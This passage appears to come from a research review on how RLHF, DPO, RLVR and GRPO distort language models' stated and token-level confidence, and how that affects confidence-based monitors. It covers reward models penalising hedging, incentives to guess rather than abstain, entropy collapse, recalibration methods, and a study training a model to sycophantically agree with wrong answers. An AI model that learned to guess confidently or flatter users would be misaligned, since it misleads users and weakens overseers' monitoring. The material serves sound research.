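Older evidence also suggests that preference training isn't the main cause of miscalibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured calibration after each stage of training and found that instruction tuning, the supervised stage, did significant damage, while three subsequent epochs of RLHF added little. The GPT-4 plots can't separate the effects of these stages because they compare only the models before and after all of post-training. Supervised training can hurt calibration even though its loss rewards matching the frequencies in the examples,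 because those frequencies may be very different from how often answers are true. The 2023 experiments found more harm from badly distributed synthetic data.

Post-training can also make confidence depend on irrelevant details. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its RLHF chat version on reworded questions. Rewording barely improved the base model's calibration, which suggests that a single phrasing already gave a good estimate. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a related finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. This is a problem for self-evaluation, which usually shows the model its own answer. The same paper notes that RLHF can shift a model's confidence towards the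 user's opinion.

### What people and reward models prefer

In practice, the reward comes from people's judgments. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined the preference data used for post-training and found that annotators mark down expressions of uncertainty, but found no matching preference for expressions of certainty. Reward models inherit this pattern. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey that covers these experiments, the reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative rewards.

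A small experiment by Zhou and colleagues may explain why a plain statement is enough. They showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People said they would rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it expressed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they said they would look up the answer about 90% of the time.

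Models that learn from such judgments should rarely hedge, and they don't hedge much. Zhou and colleagues put 284 MMLU questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic without special instructions, and only 5% of the answers contained any marker of certainty or doubt. More recently, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, but unprompted hedging had an AUROC of only 0.56 as a signal for a monitor.

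Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one then leading a standard benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers and left others direct. A sensible reward model should rank a direct right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was the hedged one, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

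Fein and colleagues partly removed this bias against hedging without retraining. They averaged the reward model's activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference as a direction representing hedging, and subtracted it from the activations before the model computed its reward. The reward models then scored direct answers higher on questions where they could already distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher where they could not. The models therefore had some usable information about their own uncertainty, which the bias had masked.

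### Leng's experiments on stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied how the bias passes from the reward model to the language model. They first compared Llama-3-8B before and after training with PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF), and Tulu-2-7B before and after DPO. Each model answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Before preference training, the models gave a range of scores, but afterward they mostly gave scores near 10.

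To see where this came from, they took about 3,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models that pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. They appended random confidence scores to the responses, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and recorded which version the reward model scored higher. The percentages below come from their counts. The last column shows results for a reward model they corrected with a method explained later.

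| Outcome | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO | Llama-3 reward model | Llama-3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response beats rejected one, no scores attached | 92% | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| High score beats low score on the same preferred response | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
| High score beats low score on the same rejected response | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |
| Rejected response with high score beats preferred one with low score | 59% | 36% | 52% | 31% |

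The third row is the clearest evidence of bias, because the two texts differ only in the score and the response is bad. In the bottom row, ArmoRM picked the rejected response in only 8% of the original pairs, but swapping in the scores raised that to 59%. Tulu-2-DPO, which acts as a reward model through its implicit reward, has a much weaker version of the same bias.

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections, neither of which needs new labels. PPO-M changes the reward model. It fine-tunes an existing one on preferred responses $y_c$ and rejected responses $y_r$, each with a high score $h$ and a low score $l$, using the loss

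$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

This trains the reward model to favour high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. Ordinary PPO then uses the corrected reward model.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It strips the confidence score from the response, gets a reward $\hat r$ for what is left, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

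$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

A response that scores 1 above average gains 0.8 if the model wrote a confidence of 0.9, and loses 0.8 if it wrote 0.1. For a response that scores 1 below average, the signs switch. The bonus is linear in the written confidence $s$, so the best strategy is to write 1 when the response will probably beat the average and 0 when it probably won't. This isn't a proper scoring rule, and a model that is 70% confident has no incentive to write 0.7. Both methods also treat a response as correct if the reward model scores it highly.

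They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts and tested them on six sets of questions, both with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning. An extra run shows what the original reward model does when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts ask for a confidence score. These are averages over all 24 combinations of model, test and answering style, calculated from their results:

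| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.7% | 0.378 | 0.560 |
| Ordinary PPO | 59.4% | 0.362 | 0.555 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, original reward model | 59.2% | 0.388 | 0.533 |
| PPO-M | 59.9% | 0.307 | 0.562 |
| PPO-C | 59.7% | 0.298 | 0.563 |

Ordinary PPO did not degrade calibration on average, although Leng and colleagues write that it did. The ECE fell slightly, mostly because accuracy rose, and the AUROC hardly changed. Ordinary PPO training didn't include prompts for confidence scores, so the reward model's bias toward high scores could not affect them directly. When training included those prompts, it could, and the damage was worst on Llama. When that model answered science questions directly, its AUROC was 0.607 after fine-tuning but 0.505 after PPO with confidence prompts. Its final accuracy of 90.4% and ECE of 0.096 add up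 to 1.00, as expected if it rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on almost every answer.

PPO-M and PPO-C clearly reduced the ECE, and the models' scores on two tests of conversation and instruction-following stayed about the same. But the models had started with an AUROC of 0.56, so the corrections made their confidence scores less inflated without making them much better at picking out errors. Results were better when Leng and colleagues added the PPO-M loss to DPO training on Mistral-7B. Over the same six tests, the average ECE fell from 0.362 for the original DPO model to 0.224, and the AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.633. This is a real gain in discrimination, but the signal is still weak and the result comes from a single model.

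### Asking the model instead

One reply to the GPT-4 plots was that a model's confidence estimate might survive RLHF even if its output probabilities no longer show it, in which case one could ask the model for it. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Just Ask for Calibration* on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat. Most of these models did not expose their probabilities, so Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as an estimate. They compared this with the confidence the model stated in several formats. In one of the better formats, the model listed four guesses and gave each a probability.

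Asking a model to state its confidence usually gave better-calibrated numbers. With four guesses, ChatGPT's expected calibration error fell from 0.140 to 0.054 on trivia, from 0.256 to 0.065 on science questions and from 0.451 to 0.203 on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. GPT-4 improved by similar proportions on science questions and TruthfulQA. Claude 1's error on trivia was about 0.075 either way. Having the model reason step by step before stating its confidence didn't help.

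The benefit for a monitor is less clear, because a monitor has to rank answers. Tian and colleagues tested ranking by measuring a model's accuracy on the answers it is surest of, averaged over every possible cut-off. By that measure, GPT-4's stated confidence did much better than confidence estimated from its sampled answers on TruthfulQA (0.619 against 0.462) and about the same on science questions. Llama-2-70B-Chat's stated confidence did worse than the sampling method on science questions (0.648 against 0.707) and on trivia. Small differences mean little, because the measure also rises with accuracy and the two methods don't always choose the same answer.

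These results are compatible with those of Leng and colleagues. Tian and colleagues compared two signals within models that had already been through RLHF, while Leng and colleagues compared the same signal before and after preference training. Training can inflate a model's stated confidence and still leave it closer to the model's actual accuracy than the output probabilities are. The models also differed greatly in size, and listing four guesses makes a model consider alternatives, whereas giving a rating from 0 to 10 does not.

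Newer models' stated confidence looks worse calibrated, although the tests are different. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) had models rate texts for qualities such as emotional intensity and humour and state their confidence. GPT-5-mini's calibration error was 0.668 for emotional intensity and 0.329 for humour, and DeepSeek-V3.2's was 0.534 for emotional intensity. Such ratings are subjective, so a model can be marked wrong on a text that people disagree about. These models have also had much more training than preference training alone, and the share of the error that came from people's dislike of hedging can't be determined without versions from before each stage.

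## What does training on checkable answers do to a model's confidence?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer, so the reward no longer depends on whether people like hedging. But the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a model that is unsure earns more on average by guessing than by saying it doesn't know.

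### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model graded this way should never abstain. Suppose the model can choose from a finite list of responses, at least one of which is right. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, it must give at least one response a chance above zero of being right, and that chance is the response's expected score. Abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better even when the best guess has a 1% chance of being right. Subtracting points for wrong answers could make abstaining the better choice, but most popular tests don't do this. Of the ten influential evaluations they reviewed, only WildBench gives even a little credit for admitting uncertainty.

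Their argument is about evaluation, which affects models indirectly because developers use scores to choose data, algorithms and final versions. RLVR trains models directly on the same grade, under which a guess can score higher than an abstention but never lower. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a hard question, and seven abstain while one guesses. If the guess is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38, so training makes guessing more likely. If the guess is wrong, all eight responses get a reward of 0, so every advantage is zero and nothing changes.

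Kalai and colleagues also measured how a simple monitor affects a model's score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, they had four leading models of late 2025 answer each question twice, then judge whether the two answers were consistent. If the answers were inconsistent, the system abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from their scores.

| Model | Right answers, without and with the monitor | Wrong answers, without and with the monitor |
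|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The monitor removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from the other. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave it out. Comparing models on accuracy alone can also favor the one that makes more errors. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

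This incentive acts on what the model writes. A model that has stopped writing "I don't know" might still give its guesses lower probabilities than its other answers, and a monitor that uses those probabilities would then work as well as before. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens.

### How far confidence drifts

Ma and colleagues, in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked the confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, during about 120 steps of GRPO training on mathematics problems. They tested it on AIME24, the 30 questions of a 2024 American mathematics competition, with eight sampled answers per question. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, equivalent to a fall in standard deviation from about 0.08 to 0.03. A monitor that flagged answers with confidence below 0.85 would have caught many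 at the start of training and almost none at the end, because its threshold would have gone from less than half a standard deviation below the mean to four standard deviations below it.

Accuracy on AIME24 also rose by 15 points, from 27.5% to 42.5%, while confidence rose by about 10. The gap between them therefore narrowed, and the expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration, fell from 0.461 to 0.370. Someone who looked only at the ECE would miss the drift in confidence and conclude that GRPO had improved the model's calibration.

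For this reason Ma and colleagues also report a positive calibration error (PCE), which keeps only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\text{PCE}=\sum_{m:\ \text{conf}(B_m)>\text{acc}(B_m)}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

It rose from 0.431 to 0.505 on AIME24, and from 0.312 to 0.362 on average over five mathematics tests.

PCE doesn't fully solve the problem, because when a model is overconfident in every bin, PCE equals ECE and still falls as accuracy rises. The published numbers also don't fit the formula. Leaving out bins can't increase the sum, so PCE can't exceed ECE, yet after training PCE was 0.505 and ECE was 0.370. Dividing by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of by all answers could produce this result. The mean confidence is also inconsistent with the reported ECE, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between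 mean confidence and accuracy, which is at least 0.55 here. The rise in confidence and the loss of spread are probably real, but the exact amount of overconfidence is uncertain.

AUROC, which depends only on ranking, avoids these problems. These are averages over the five mathematics tests, calculated from the results for each test:

| Signal | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
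| Token probabilities, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.776 |
| Token probabilities, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Stated confidence improved on both calibration measures, but its AUROC fell almost to chance. The AUROC for token probabilities fell much less, by under 0.03 on average, and rose on one of the five tests. In a separate run on programming problems, it rose on all three tests, including from 0.659 to 0.788 on one version of LiveCodeBench. So GRPO can make a model more confident in all its answers and still leave the right ones ranked above the wrong ones, at least when the monitor reads token probabilities.

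### Does the reward require a single answer?

Ma and colleagues explain the drift with a theorem. They claim that, without a term that preserves entropy, any policy that maximizes expected accuracy must put all its probability on a single response, including every reasoning step. If that were true, the reward would make extreme confidence unavoidable.

The claim is too strong. For one question, the expected reward is the total probability of the right responses:

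$$J=\sum_{y\ \text{right}}\pi(y\mid x)$$

Expected reward reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the model puts no probability on wrong responses. If a result has two valid derivations, a model that uses each half the time earns the same reward as one that always uses the first. The proof relies on a linear programming theorem, which guarantees that at least one optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response. The theorem doesn't rule out other optimal policies, and according to the longer proof in the appendix, any distribution over correct responses does equally well.

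Adding a KL penalty doesn't force the model to use a single derivation either. With such a penalty, the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between any two responses that have the same reward, and all correct responses do. If the reference model is three times as likely to produce one correct derivation as another, the best policy is too.

Another difficulty with using this theorem to explain overconfidence is that a policy that reaches the maximum never answers the question wrong, so its confidence is justified. Ma and colleagues suggest that extreme confidence on the training questions carries over to similar questions where the favoured answer is wrong. That is plausible, but it depends on how the network generalizes, which the theorem doesn't cover.

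### Why probability concentrates anyway

If the reward doesn't favour one right response over another, the concentration has to come from how training gets to the maximum. The simplest case shows how. Suppose the model chooses from a list of complete responses, each with its own logit $z$, and its current accuracy is $p$. An average policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y=\eta\,\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-p\big)$$

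The factor $\pi(y)$ is there because the model can learn only from responses that it samples, and it samples likely ones more often. For two right responses $a$ and $b$, the difference is

$$\Delta z_a-\Delta z_b=\eta\,\big(\pi(a)-\pi(b)\big)(1-p)$$

Whichever response started ahead gets further ahead, until there are no wrong responses left to replace. Suppose the model starts with a 30% chance of response $a$, 10% of response $b$ and 60% of a single wrong response. Following the formula in very small steps gives:

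| | $a$ (right) | $b$ (right) | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Midway | 79% | 10% | 11% |
| Later | 94% | 4.5% | 1.3% |

The odds between the two right responses rise from 3:1 to 21:1, although both earn the same reward throughout. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, a paper from May 2026, finds the same pattern in a simulation of GRPO with three equally correct outputs. In the simulation, the most likely output gets more samples, then larger updates, and eventually nearly all the probability.

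Language models also lose variety, even though they don't have a separate logit for each response. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B produced fewer kinds of solution after training in 14 of 15 comparisons. It solved 73 of 128 unseen Python problems in more than one way before training, but only 22 after one run. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found a milder effect on mathematics when they trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using six RLVR algorithms. Variety among correct strategies shrank in every run they could measure, but by no more than about 16%.

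Losing variety in derivations affects some monitors more than others. Token entropy falls when a model settles on one derivation, but semantic entropy over final answers doesn't, because it already counts different derivations of the same number as one meaning.

### Entropy collapse

Token entropy generally falls during this training, an effect researchers call "entropy collapse". Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured it in 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and code without a KL penalty. Entropy dropped towards zero in every run. On average, 73% of the drop and 76% of the improvement in test performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. A monitor's threshold could therefore go out of date early in a training run.

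Their explanation uses an approximation for how the entropy $H$ of the next-token distribution changes after a small update to the logits:

$$\Delta H\approx-\text{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\,\Delta z(v)\big)$$

Entropy falls when an update mostly raises the logits of tokens the model already favoured, and goes up when it raises the logit of a rare token instead. Yu and colleagues compared a formula for this effect with the entropy changes between saved versions of their models, and it predicted the right direction in 42 of 44 cases.

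RLVR raises the logits of tokens that lead to right answers, so the covariance in the formula is large when the tokens the model rates most probable tend to be the right ones. Cui and colleagues take the high covariance early in training as a sign that the model's confidence is well calibrated. On that reading, entropy falls fastest when confidence is a good guide to correctness, which is awkward for monitoring because that is also when a monitor based on confidence works best.

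Cui and colleagues say that a model trades entropy for performance, and they fit the relationship with an exponential curve. But a model doesn't have to give up entropy to improve. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its original level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and ended higher than that of the model trained without the bonus.

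Jin and colleagues also prevented the collapse in entropy with a small change to GRPO's clipping rule. Clipping stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than a set proportion, usually 20%. A token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can only reach 1.2%, so the rule restricts rare tokens the most. When they raised the upper limit to 28%, entropy increased during training. This fix isn't reliable, because Ma and colleagues used the same limit and their model still became much more confident.

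Jin and colleagues also connect entropy to errors. Before training, their model gave the tokens of right answers a higher average log-probability than those of wrong answers. GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the gap. Adding an entropy bonus reduced this effect, and adding an entropy penalty increased it. Because they varied the entropy term themselves, this is better evidence than a correlation, though it comes from one model.

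The narrower gap is not necessarily the loss of discrimination they take it to be. Log-probabilities move closer together as they approach zero, and if they are compressed evenly, their ranking doesn't change. Their figures show that confidence in wrong answers rose, but not whether a new threshold could still catch those answers.

Experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that some of the ranking survives. In all 12 of their trained models, wrong answers still had higher average token entropy than right ones. Harder questions could produce this pattern on their own, so Yu and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers to the same question. Wrong answers again had higher entropy in all 12 models, and the difference was statistically clear in 10. The other two were trained with GTPO, an algorithm that drove entropy close to zero early in training.

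This comparison leaves out the cases that matter most for a monitor, which are questions the model nearly always gets wrong in the same way. It includes only questions with at least eight right and eight wrong answers, and just 40 to 57 of the 200 test questions met that requirement, depending on the model. RLVR also has trouble correcting such consistent errors. If the right answer has a probability of 2%, a group of eight samples contains no right answer about 85% of the time, and the question then provides no training signal under GRPO.

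### How GRPO's normalization rewards overconfidence

So far the reward has depended only on whether an answer is right. A developer could instead have the model state a probability and reward it with a proper scoring rule, which gives an honest probability the best expected score. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that GRPO can undermine even this incentive for honesty, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

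They use tasks with random outcomes. The model predicts the probability $\hat p$ that an event will happen, and its reward is $\log\hat p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it doesn't. Suppose the true probability is 70%, and half the predictions in a group are 0.7 while the other half are 0.9. All of them face the same outcome. If the event happens, 0.9 earns slightly more than 0.7. If it doesn't, 0.9 earns much less. The advantage of predicting 0.9 then depends on whether GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

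| Advantage of predicting 0.9 | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean subtracted | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| Then divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Subtracting the mean leaves a large penalty for being overconfident and wrong, so the calibrated prediction of 0.7 scores better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the small gain for being overconfident and right the same size as the large loss for being wrong. The overconfident prediction then scores better on average, because the event happens more often than not.

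With a wider range of predictions the cancellation isn't exact, but the bias has the same cause. Bereket and Leskovec show that in large groups GRPO's expected advantage is approximately

$$\frac{p\,\big(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\big)}{\sigma_1+\epsilon}+\frac{(1-p)\,\big(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\big)}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}$$

where $p$ is the true probability, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and typical standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the same when it doesn't, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. As predictions gather above 0.5, $\sigma_0$ grows larger than $\sigma_1$, and the second term, which contains the penalty, counts for less. The model then makes more extreme predictions, which increases the imbalance further.

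The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate, and a minimal model that chose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. The second used results from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a pattern of gene expression in human cells.

| Training | ECE, artificial data | AUROC, artificial data | ECE, gene data | AUROC, gene data |
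|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |

AUROC measures how well the predictions rank events that happened above events that didn't. Accuracy was nearly the same with and without the division, since predictions of 0.99 and 0.7 are both above one half. On the artificial data, GRPO predicted 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. This lowered AUROC because a category with a rate of 55% got the same prediction as one with a rate of 95%. No correction applied to the predictions afterwards could tell the two apart.

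PPO, which doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, also gave well-calibrated predictions on both tasks. The gene result may make GRPO look somewhat worse than it would in practice. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated a late version of the model, but its reward on validation data had started to fall much earlier, and a developer would probably have stopped training sooner.

These results don't explain the drift in Qwen3-8B. With an ordinary reward of 1 or 0, two right answers in a group get the same advantage however confident they are, so there is no overconfidence penalty for the division to shrink. The division can still prolong the concentration on favoured responses. At 99% accuracy, the standard deviation in a large group is about 0.1, so dividing by it makes the updates about ten times larger when they would otherwise be fading. But the Python run that ended with 22 problems solved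 in several ways used Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division, so variety can disappear without it.

The distortion is also more varied when there are more than two outcomes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, a paper on training models to forecast news events, show that in large groups the division changes the target from the true probabilities $q(k)$ to

$$\tilde q(k)\propto\frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

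where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rewards when outcome $k$ occurs. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Ignoring $\epsilon$, some invented values of $\sigma_k$ show what can happen:

| $\sigma_k$ for the three outcomes | Probabilities that training aims for | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 60%, 30%, 10% | None |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 75%, 19%, 6% | Sharper |
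| 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 43%, 43%, 14% | Flatter |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 | 38%, 56%, 6% | A different favourite |

The $\sigma_k$ depend on the model's current predictions, so the target changes during training. The formula describes a single update with the evidence held fixed, so it can't predict where a whole run will end.

When Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, they saw only the first kind of distortion. They trained it with each of two proper scoring rules. Under both, dividing by the standard deviation made the forecasts too sharp and their scores worse, while the share of events for which the model's top choice was right stayed about the same. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the forecasts still separated likely events from unlikely ones about as well as before. The distortion was milder than on artificial data, where predictions collapsed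 to two values and the differences between categories were lost.

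## Is the damage a shifted scale or a lost signal, and can it be repaired?

Training that raises a model's confidence may only shift the scale, so that right answers still score higher than wrong ones. A few hundred labelled answers may then be enough to fit a correction or choose a new threshold. But if right answers no longer score higher, the score has lost information that rescaling can't restore. AUROC is a better test for this loss than ECE because it depends only on the ranking.

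### What recalibration can change

Temperature scaling is the most widely used correction, according to *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods. It divides all of a model's logits by one number $T$ before converting them into probabilities, and a $T$ above 1 makes an overconfident model less sure. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe the usual way to choose $T$: take labelled examples that the model hasn't seen, and find the value that gives the right labels the highest average log-probability. For a monitor that uses a single yes/no probability $c$, such as self-evaluation, the corrected score is

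$$c_T=\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\Big)$$

With $T=3$, confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 become 0.82, 0.68 and 0.53. All three fall but stay in the same order, because the formula rises with $c$ for any positive $T$, so the AUROC can't change. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) shows this in practice with models that answer yes or no to whether one variable directly causes another. Raising the temperature lowered Gemma-31B's ECE on several datasets and left its AUROC almost the same.

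With more than two options, temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. For example, a model might put 64% on one option and 12% on each of three others for one question, and 60% and 40% on the two options for another. At $T=2$, confidence in the first answer drops to 43% and in the second only to 55%, so the second now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that such reordering helps only a little. In their tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling lowered the ECE but hardly improved the choice of which answers to withhold. Averaging five separately trained networks improved that choice much more, because it added information missing from the single network's score.

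Matrix scaling is more flexible. It replaces the logits $\mathbf z$ with $\mathbf W\mathbf z+\mathbf b$, where $\mathbf W$ is a matrix and $\mathbf b$ a list of offsets, so it can correct a model that picks the letter A too often. It can also change which answer ranks first. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of this linear kind that never does. Matrix scaling also needs more data, because it has $k(k+1)$ parameters for $k$ options, or 20 for four options. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) add penalties to stop it from fitting noise in small samples. For a yes/no probability, matrix scaling reduces to a slope and an offset, so it preserves the order of the probabilities as long as the slope is positive.

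Recalibration can also do harm. If the model gets every calibration question right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the model certain of every answer. Histogram binning, another common method, gives all answers within a range of confidence the same corrected score. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for monitors because it erases the order of the answers within each range.

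### Three kinds of further training on one model

Xie and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of how training methods affect the two kinds of damage. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained three copies for 1,600 steps each on the same questions from their seven benchmarks. One copy had supervised fine-tuning on right answers, one had GRPO and one had DPO. The training data also included self-evaluation questions, in which the model had to say whether a given answer was correct. The averages over the seven benchmarks were:

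| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The averages for GRPO don't support the paper's abstract, which says that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". AUROC barely moved, and ECE fell because accuracy rose. Alibaba had already trained the starting model with GRPO, so the experiment shows the effect of a second round and can't show how much harm the first did.

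The GRPO average also combines two opposite changes. On the four benchmarks where confidence is the probability of a label, mean AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.778. The largest drop, from 0.750 to 0.700, was on AG News, which tests sorting news articles by subject. On the three benchmarks that use self-evaluation, mean AUROC rose from 0.822 to 0.851, probably because this run rewarded the model for judging answers correctly, which ordinary RLVR does not do.

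Nearly all of DPO's decline came from GSM8K (school math problems), where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. When Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into tenths by confidence, the least confident tenth was 82% right and the other nine were between 93% and 98% right, in no clear order. This is a lost signal, because no threshold above the lowest tenth separates right answers from wrong ones.

On TriviaQA questions with retrieved documents, the DPO model's accuracy was about 94% in the middle tenths by confidence and 88% in the most confident tenth. A correction that rises and then falls could make some use of this pattern. Berta and colleagues show that even in a simple two-class problem, the best correction can be quadratic in the logit, which allows it to rise and then fall. The standard methods for correcting a yes/no probability can't produce this shape.

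Supervised fine-tuning improved the ranking as well as the scale, so it did more than recalibrate. But the model learned from answers labelled right or wrong, and the test questions came from the same seven benchmarks as the training examples. Kadavath and colleagues' predictor, trained on trivia, did poorly on a different kind of question, which is a reason to doubt that the whole gain would carry over to new tasks.

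### A saturated scale that still ranks

Xie and colleagues also tried the confidence scores in a working system. The model answered TriviaQA questions from memory, and if its self-evaluation fell below a threshold, the system retrieved documents and had it answer again. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions that triggered retrieval from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%.

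It would be easy to conclude that the original model's confidence was useless for about 70% of the questions, but its accuracy in each tenth shows otherwise:

| Tenth of answers, from least to most confident | Original: confidence | Original: accuracy | Fine-tuned: confidence | Fine-tuned: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.234 | 24% | 0.228 | 15% |
| Fifth | 1.000 | 45% | 0.457 | 44% |
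| Seventh | 1.000 | 74% | 0.784 | 81% |
| Tenth | 1.000 | 94% | 0.938 | 98% |

From the fifth tenth of questions up to the most confident tenth, the original model's average confidence rounds to 1.000, yet its accuracy doubles. The later decimal places still preserve the ranking. A threshold set by rank, such as "retrieve for the least confident 58% of questions", would have given the original model the same range of retrieval rates as the fine-tuned one. Setting this threshold requires no labels, only a sample of recent scores. But those scores need the extra decimals, so the ranking would be lost if a provider rounded probabilities to three places.

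The fine-tuned model's better ranking had a smaller effect than the retrieval rates suggest. Retrieving for 19.4% of questions raised its accuracy by 8.3 points, while retrieving for 21.5% raised the original model's by 7.9 points.

### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested a reward that should be worse for confidence than anything in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 3,000 trivia questions, each paired with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with the user, lost 1 for contradicting the user, and could earn up to half a point more for words like "definitely".

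Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p=0.38$). A control model trained on the right answers instead had an ECE of 0.099.

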